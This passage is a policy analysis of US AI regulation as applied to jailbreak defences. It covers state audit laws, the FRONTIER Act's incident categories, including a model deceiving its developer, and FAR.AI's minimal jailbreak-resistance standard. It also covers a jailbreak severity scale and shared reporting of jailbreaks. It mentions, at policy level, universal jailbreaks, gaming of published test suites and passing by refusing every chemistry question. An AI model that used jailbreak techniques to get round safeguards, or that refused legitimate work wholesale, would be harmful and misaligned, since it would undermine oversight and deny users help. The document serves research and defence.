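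American states have disagreed mainly about audits. After fierce opposition, New York's legislators removed a requirement that developers hire outside evaluators. California's added one in July 2025 and then removed it, while Illinois kept its version. Even there, an audit can be only as demanding as the standard it applies, so a developer with a weak protocol can pass if auditors check it against that protocol.

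The state laws also target catastrophes, which they define by thresholds such as 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so they may do little about ordinary cybercrime, which accounts for some of the requests that Fable 5 blocks. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. When Anthropic endorsed the law, it warned that some powerful models might fall below that threshold.

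Federal measures are weaker still. After Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview in April, the White House considered making companies prove that their models were safe before release, but the order it issued in June set up only a voluntary programme. CAISI now has testing agreements with most of the leading American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI), but the agreements do not commit them to passing the tests. The Associated Press reported that the September accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A signatory that dropped its classifiers would face embarrassment but no legal penalty under the accord.

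The export order that took Fable 5 off the market applied to only one company. If other developers' models had similar gaps, the order put that company at a greater disadvantage.

### What Congress might do

As of 2 December 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes the debate over whether such a law should override state laws. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original version would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

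Trahan is rewriting the bill as a national minimum. Her November outline would keep stricter state laws and override weaker ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). She may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill's prospects may improve because Democrats will control both houses from January, but the president opposes strict rules and can still veto it. In February, his administration helped to stop a disclosure bill in Utah, calling it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

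The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident": tampering with or theft of a model's weights, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer. A universal jailbreak that has not yet caused harm does not clearly fit any of them, so a developer could learn that its misuse defences had failed completely and have no incident to report. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law uses nearly the same list.

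That proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), goes further in other ways. Published in June, it would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. An independent evaluator would examine each developer's models and safeguards and publish its opinion. A government agency could then seek fines, stop further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already on sale.

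Two of its provisions bear directly on competition. The first would require models with equal capabilities to meet the same standards. The second would require a developer to publish an explanation whenever it released a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier one of similar ability. This disclosure would help rivals see whether a company was lowering its defences, although a company that loosened the classifier on an existing model might not have to say so.

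Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator would judge whether a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" remained after safeguards. The proposal sets no required level of robustness, so two evaluators could reach different conclusions about the same model. Anthropic expects some companies to look for the most lenient evaluator and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign them at random in important cases.

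*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes an OpenAI proposal in which the evaluator cannot block a release. It notes that most of what the proposal depends on, including definitions of the thresholds and organisations able to do the assessments, does not yet exist. Anthropic admits that this is true of independent evaluators. Neither company's plan could even out costs between developers until there is an agreed way to measure a defence.

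### A minimum standard for resisting jailbreaks

FAR.AI has proposed a common rule, the Minimal Standard, which requires that no known or easily discovered combination of common jailbreaks can reliably get a model to give usable help with CBRN weapons, explosives or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues call this a floor, because a model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the test. They argue that developers can meet it at low cost with published methods, such as filters on questions and answers, probes, and monitoring of the model's reasoning.

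The standard could save money in two ways. Buyers and regulators could rely on one shared test instead of commissioning their own, and small developers would know what they had to achieve. The test is cheap because software assembles and runs the attacks, although "low cost" is FAR.AI's judgement and it does not give a budget. The strongest defences FAR.AI tested took more than a year of work, so a deadline of a few months could be expensive for a developer starting late.

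A law would need to be more precise than the standard. It would have to define words such as "reliably" with a number, and one candidate is the 75% success rate that FAR.AI uses to define a universal jailbreak. The law would also need a limit on false refusals, since a model could otherwise pass by refusing every question about chemistry. Without that limit, the rule would favor developers with the widest safety margins, and their customers would have more legitimate requests refused.

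The test is also easier to prepare for than a real attack. A developer could train its model to recognise the 67 published techniques and remain vulnerable to others. Regulators could keep some attacks secret and change them often. Version 1.0 of the standard leaves out adaptive attacks, though FAR.AI plans to revise it as attacks improve.

Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit most from making this version compulsory, because their models withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test while Google's and xAI's did not. Their advantage is a reason to check the standard for bias, but not to reject it, since a minimum that every developer already met would change nothing. FAR.AI could also benefit, because it tests models for several developers before release and a compulsory test could bring it more work.

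### A scale for judging jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much a particular jailbreak mattered, a question that a minimum standard does not settle. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. Its four axes are capability gain (beyond the tools attackers already have), breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability.

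The total of the four scores gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise this level, for instance when no quick fix exists, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been rated serious. The same output today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

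By Anthropic's account, the technique that Amazon's researchers reported would also score zero, since weaker models found the same flaws. Officials could have replied that nobody yet knew what else the technique might unlock, and raised the level. The scale would have narrowed the argument to questions that testers could investigate, namely which other models can do the same thing and how much guidance they need.

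Judging a jailbreak's severity against the help attackers can already get elsewhere lets developers relax old blocks when open models catch up. But if one company sells a capable model with weak defences, a jailbreak of a rival's better-defended model also counts as less serious. One careless developer could therefore reduce the pressure on all the others to fix their jailbreaks.

The discoverability score has a similar weakness. A jailbreak scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so a developer could lower its ratings by making researchers sign non-disclosure agreements. Confidentiality reduces the immediate danger, but somebody else may find the same technique.

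Anthropic had an obvious interest in a scale that would probably have rated the June jailbreak low. Yet the scale disadvantages whichever company has the most capable model, because a jailbreak of that model is more likely to unlock something new. An outside body could reduce the risk of bias by doing the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who support the scale, want independent experts to hear appeals, because developers have a reason to understate how badly their defences failed.

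### Cheaper ways to cooperate

Companies can reduce some costs without waiting for a law. The simplest step is to tell each other about jailbreaks, since one technique often works on several models. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement.

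They also propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them, warn every affected developer at once, and let researchers publish after developers have had time to fix the problem. Computer security has worked this way since 1988, when Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center began handling reports of software flaws. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process, though the tool depends on developers choosing to respond.

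A clearing house would let developers share fixed costs. If five developers each staffed a reporting desk around the clock, they would need more than 20 people in total. One shared desk could do the first sorting of reports with far fewer, although each company would still need engineers to fix its own model. The clearing house could also hold examples for training classifiers, which would help small developers most.

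Legal protection for researchers would cost developers even less. Testing a model for dangerous answers usually breaks its terms of use, and developers' promises not to take legal action against security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. A promise that clearly covers them would encourage more reports. Criminals might claim to be researchers, so the clearing house would check the identity of anyone who submits a report.

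Legal risk also gives developers a reason to ignore reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite scholars who warn that a written record of a known risk could later help victims prove negligence. A law could protect the act of receiving a report, but broad immunity from lawsuits would be a mistake, because the risk of being sued gives companies some reason to maintain their defences.

Competition law limits how far rivals can cooperate on their own. Companies that share a jailbreak and its fix reveal little about their prices or launch plans. An agreement to delay new models, or to refuse the same categories of paying work, looks more like a pact to restrict what customers can buy, and companies might need government approval or a law requiring the restriction. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gives companies some antitrust protection when they exchange information about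 cyber threats. A House draft would extend that act through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The act might cover a jailbreak used for hacking, but it is less suited to one that gets a model to help with dangerous biology.

### Would the rules favour large companies?

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, calls Anthropic's approach "regulatory capture". He argues that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily follow. He compares a new agency to the American offices that license drivers, calling it a "DMV for AI", and says models would wait in long queues for approval while China's developers carried on without the same limits.

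*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes compulsory tests by a government agency or licensed private evaluators, with power to block or reverse a release. Amodei argues for such an agency by comparing AI with aircraft, cars and drugs. In response to the charge of regulatory capture, he says Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down the leading companies and exempt smaller ones (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

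The proposed thresholds mostly support Amodei's argument. A developer with $500 million in revenue would spend only 0.8% of its revenue on the $4 million safeguards team in the earlier example. Google and xAI, neither of which is a struggling start-up, would have to do much of the catching up. Anthropic would still gain if its rivals had to pay for defences that it already has.

With exemptions, however, a company with modest revenue could train a very capable model and sell it with weak defences, and attackers would turn to that model. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may need less computing power over time, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

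Differing state laws are another burden on smaller firms. At the panel that Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, said inconsistent rules could push some services out of whole states. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure is almost no help in estimating what misuse defences cost.

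Whether common rules would create the queues Sacks warns about depends on how the rules work. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could act when a developer skipped a required evaluation or an evaluator found serious risk, but most releases would not need its approval. A system closer to aircraft certification could cause significant delays. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, and a four-week queue would take up about 15% of those six months. If every American developer waited equally long, none would gain on the others, but a foreign seller might.

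Rules can also go out of date before they take effect. Amodei admits that laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless work and missed the most important risks, and says this is why Anthropic supported only disclosure rules at first. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose bill the White House opposed, objects to freezing state laws for three years because "Three years is a lifetime in AI." A law could leave the details of the test to an agency that revises them every year. That would keep the standard current but give officials more discretion, which a company might fear after Anthropic's experience in June. Anthropic's framework would let developers challenge decisions in court and could require the agency to get a judge's order before acting.

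### Developers outside the rules

Kahn answers Sacks's point about China by noting that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. This shows China is willing to regulate AI, but labels do not stop anyone from getting help with a weapon. If Chinese developers face no comparable duty to resist jailbreaks, American rules could even out costs among American companies but leave the gap with foreign ones in place. The gap would matter less where customers already choose mainly on price, since defences explain little of the difference between Fable's prices and Kimi's.

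Sacks's charge of capture is stronger for open-weight models. Their developers would find it nearly impossible to meet a rule that required every covered model to resist jailbreaks after release, because users can remove the defences. Such a rule could amount to a ban on releasing the weights of the most capable models, which would benefit companies that sell closed ones. Amodei says he wants rules that allow open models while addressing their specific risks. One possibility is a worst-case test before release. FAR.AI's standard does not yet solve this problem.

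The FRONTIER Act's July text would at least cover such releases, because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. Enforcing the Act against a developer in Beijing would be difficult. A US regulator might stop American cloud companies from offering the model, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded.
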